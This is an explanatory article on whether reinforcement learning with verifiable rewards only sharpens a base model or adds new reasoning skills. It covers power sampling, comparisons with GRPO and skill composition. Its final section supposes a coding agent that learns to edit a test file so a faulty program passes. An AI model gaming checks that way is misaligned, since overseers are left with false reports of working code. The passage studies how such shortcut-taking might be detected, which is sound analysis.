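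Even when training only selects among existing patterns, it can take a long time to find the best one. For example, three patterns might start with shares of 5%, 70% and 25% and succeed 90%, 60% and 10% of the time. Overall accuracy is then 49%, so their advantages are +0.41, +0.11 and −0.39. Under the plain policy gradient, each logit moves in proportion to share times advantage, which is 0.021 for the best pattern and 0.077 for the second-best. The best pattern loses share at first because its logit rises less than the share-weighted average of 0.031. It starts to gain only after growth in the second-best pattern has brought accuracy closer to 60%, which removes most of that pattern's advantage.

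Chen and colleagues call this the entanglement stage. In their formula, its length can grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern becomes rarer. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples can shorten the stage by making the best pattern more common before reinforcement learning starts.

### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If RLVR only makes likely responses more likely, we should be able to get the same accuracy without training by favoring those responses when sampling from the base model. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du test this with power sampling, which draws whole responses with probabilities proportional to $p^\alpha$.

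Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature because it accounts for what can follow each token. Suppose a model starts with "A" 40% of the time and "B" 60% of the time. "A" has only one possible continuation, while "B" has two equally likely ones, so the three complete responses have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. At a temperature of 0.25, the model starts with "A" only 16% of the time, since "B" is the more likely first token. Power sampling with $\alpha=4$ starts with "A" 61% of the time, since "A" leads to the most likely complete response.

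Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO training on maths problems. HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA consists of science questions. All scores are percentages.

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
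| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 86% of GRPO's gain for both Qwen models. It also kept more variety than GRPO did. With many attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved as many problems with power sampling as with ordinary sampling, and more than the GRPO model solved.

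Much of GRPO's gain in the two Qwen models came from making the sampling less random. Low temperature alone recovered 67% of the gain for one model and 54% for the other. We can learn little about reinforcement learning in general from the Phi-3.5-mini results, because GRPO barely improved that model's maths and made its programming worse.

Zhang and colleagues used a stricter baseline, ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18%, 19% and 27% of the gain from training for their three pairs of models. It mostly made Qwen3-4B-Base more reliable on problems it could already solve. With eight attempts per problem, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems and ordinary sampling solved 408. Power sampling solved only two problems that ordinary sampling missed, and missed ten that ordinary sampling solved. On AIME 2024 and 2025, power sampling made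 Qwen3-8B-Base less accurate than choosing the most probable token at every step.

Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. In Karan and Du's experiment, GRPO increased the average response length from 600 to 671 tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it doubled the length of AIME responses to about 6,500 tokens. A mild change in the model may be easier to reproduce by sharpening than a shift to long reasoning with frequent checks.

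Sharpening also can't correct a mistake that the base model usually makes. If a wrong response has a probability of 70% and the right one 30%, power sampling with $\alpha=4$ reduces the right one's probability to 3%, while training with a reward would increase it. RLVR can therefore do more than sharpen, even when it only reweights.

Power sampling also takes much more compute than ordinary sampling. Karan and Du estimate that it generates 8.84 times as many tokens for responses of 679 tokens. This multiple grows in proportion to response length, so with the same settings it would be about 85 for responses of 6,500 tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports comparable accuracy with a method that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

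A later method, described in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026), uses the probability of a response but also favours responses for which the model's internal layers stay uncertain for longer. With three 7-billion-parameter models, it scored slightly below GRPO on the maths tests and above it on GPQA. The result supports the idea that base models can reason better than ordinary sampling suggests, but it doesn't test sharpening alone because the method also uses the layers' uncertainty.

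### When the base model would have chosen differently

The strongest direct evidence that reinforcement learning does more than reweight plausible tokens is that it sometimes promotes implausible ones. Clip-higher lets training promote some tokens to which the base model gave very low probability, and DAPO sometimes replaces a token to which the base model gave high probability. The base model could already produce a reasoning step that depends on such an unlikely token, but only very rarely.

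A few exceptions can greatly change a response's probability. Raising one token's probability from 0.005 to 0.5 makes the response 100 times more probable, while four separate increases from 0.2 to 0.6 together make it 81 times more probable. The Qwen Pilot Team suggests that rare promotions may contribute to better reasoning, and notes that its stronger models had more of them. That comparison is weak evidence because DAPO and SimpleRL also differ in other ways, including their training data.

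Cross-sampling could test this more directly by letting the trained model intervene as before but blocking every token with a base probability below 0.01. If accuracy barely fell, the rare promotions of such tokens would be unnecessary. A sharp drop would mean that reweighting plausible tokens couldn't account for the whole gain.

### Can training compose old skills into new ones?

A model could also learn something new without promoting any unlikely tokens. In the example with 38 decision points, it might learn from short problems and then solve long ones that the base model never solved. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning creates new skills by combining old ones. They tested this on string transformations. For example, if $f$ reverses a string and $g$ doubles every letter, a model that can do both separately has to work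 out that $f(g(\text{ab}))$ is "bbaa".

*Composition-RL* (2026) tests composition on maths problems by feeding the answer to one problem into the next. It trained models on chains of two problems and tested them on chains of three. The comparison models were trained with reinforcement learning on the original, separate problems.

| Model size | Trained on separate problems | Trained on chains of two |
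|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The improvement carried over to chains longer than any in the training set. This doesn't necessarily mean the models acquired a new skill, because the comparison models could already solve many of the longer chains. If solving a chain takes three independent successes, a rise in the success rate on each part from 74% to 89% would account for the 4B model's gain. Showing that training taught composition itself would require measuring success on the parts separately and checking whether the chains improved more than the gains on the parts would explain.

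Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each solution to Countdown as a tree of operations, in which every subtree is a smaller task. A balanced solution such as $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ combines two separate results, while a right-heavy one such as $a-(b\div(c+d))$ nests each further operation on the right. After reinforcement learning, the models could solve problems with more numbers and tree shapes they hadn't seen in training. They mastered shallow, balanced trees first and kept having trouble with right-heavy ones.

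Improvement on longer problems alone doesn't easily explain these results, because solutions of the same depth varied in difficulty with their shape. But the base model may still be able to produce a shape that was missing from the reinforcement-learning data. Comparing success on each shape before and after training, with many samples, would show which solutions were new in practice.

*OMEGA* (2025) found much less transfer. Training on individual maths skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that combined them. For instance, accuracy didn't improve on problems that combined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

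The difference may arise because *Composition-RL* trained on combined problems, while *OMEGA* trained on separate skills and then tested combinations. A model that has practised combining two steps may extend this to three, but one that has practised only the individual steps may never learn to connect them. *OMEGA* similarly concludes that composition improves only when the skills are closely related and joint training has reinforced them enough.

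*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* also attributes reinforcement learning's gains on unfamiliar tasks to recombination, and gives a formal model of it. If that is right, the results fit both sides of the debate, because the parts come from the base model but reinforcement learning can combine them in ways the base model almost never would.

### Other models and tasks

The token-level evidence comes mainly from open models and mathematics. *Sparse but Critical* covers Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on competition maths and graduate-level science questions, and Zhang and colleagues add a small Llama model. These experiments don't show that changes are equally sparse in the most capable commercial models. DAPO changed more positions than SimpleRL and gained more accuracy, so much more reinforcement learning might change many more positions. Testing this requires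 next-token probabilities from both the trained model and its base model, and outside researchers can rarely get both for a leading commercial model.

Small changes could add up to more over long tasks. The average divergence of 0.01 nats per token in the earlier example would total 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens. Even if reinforcement learning changed the model's predictions at as small a share of tokens as in the maths experiments, the model's behaviour could differ much more from the base model's by the end of a long task.

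When an agent uses tools, the text it processes includes search results and program output. Neither the base model nor the trained one wrote these, so a comparison of the two should leave those positions out. A single changed token can also have larger consequences than in a maths solution, because it might make the agent open a different file or delete one, and the agent can't always undo that.

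### Could reweighting give a model new aims?

Even if training only reweights existing behavior, it could still give a model new aims. We judge a system's aims largely by what it does reliably, and reweighting can change that a great deal.

Suppose a coding agent fixes a faulty program in 8% of attempts, edits the test to make the program pass in 2%, and fails in the other 90%. If the automatic check accepts both fixes and edited tests, the agent at the KL-regularised optimum with a small $\beta$ fixes the program 80% of the time and edits the test 20% of the time. Pattern-selection theory predicts that training would instead lead the agent to edit the test almost every time, because editing always works and trying to fix the program works only about 8% of the time. Nothing the agent does would be new in any of the three senses, and the first token of a file name could determine which approach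 it takes.

This case is hypothetical, and the maths experiments don't show that it happens. Even if an agent habitually edited tests, that wouldn't prove it has an aim. Better evidence would be that it keeps trying to make the tests pass when circumstances change, for example by finding another shortcut once the test files are locked. Jensen–Shannon divergence can't detect this, because it compares predictions at one position at a time. A change in style alone can make it large, and it can be small even when the model has become much more likely to take a shortcut.
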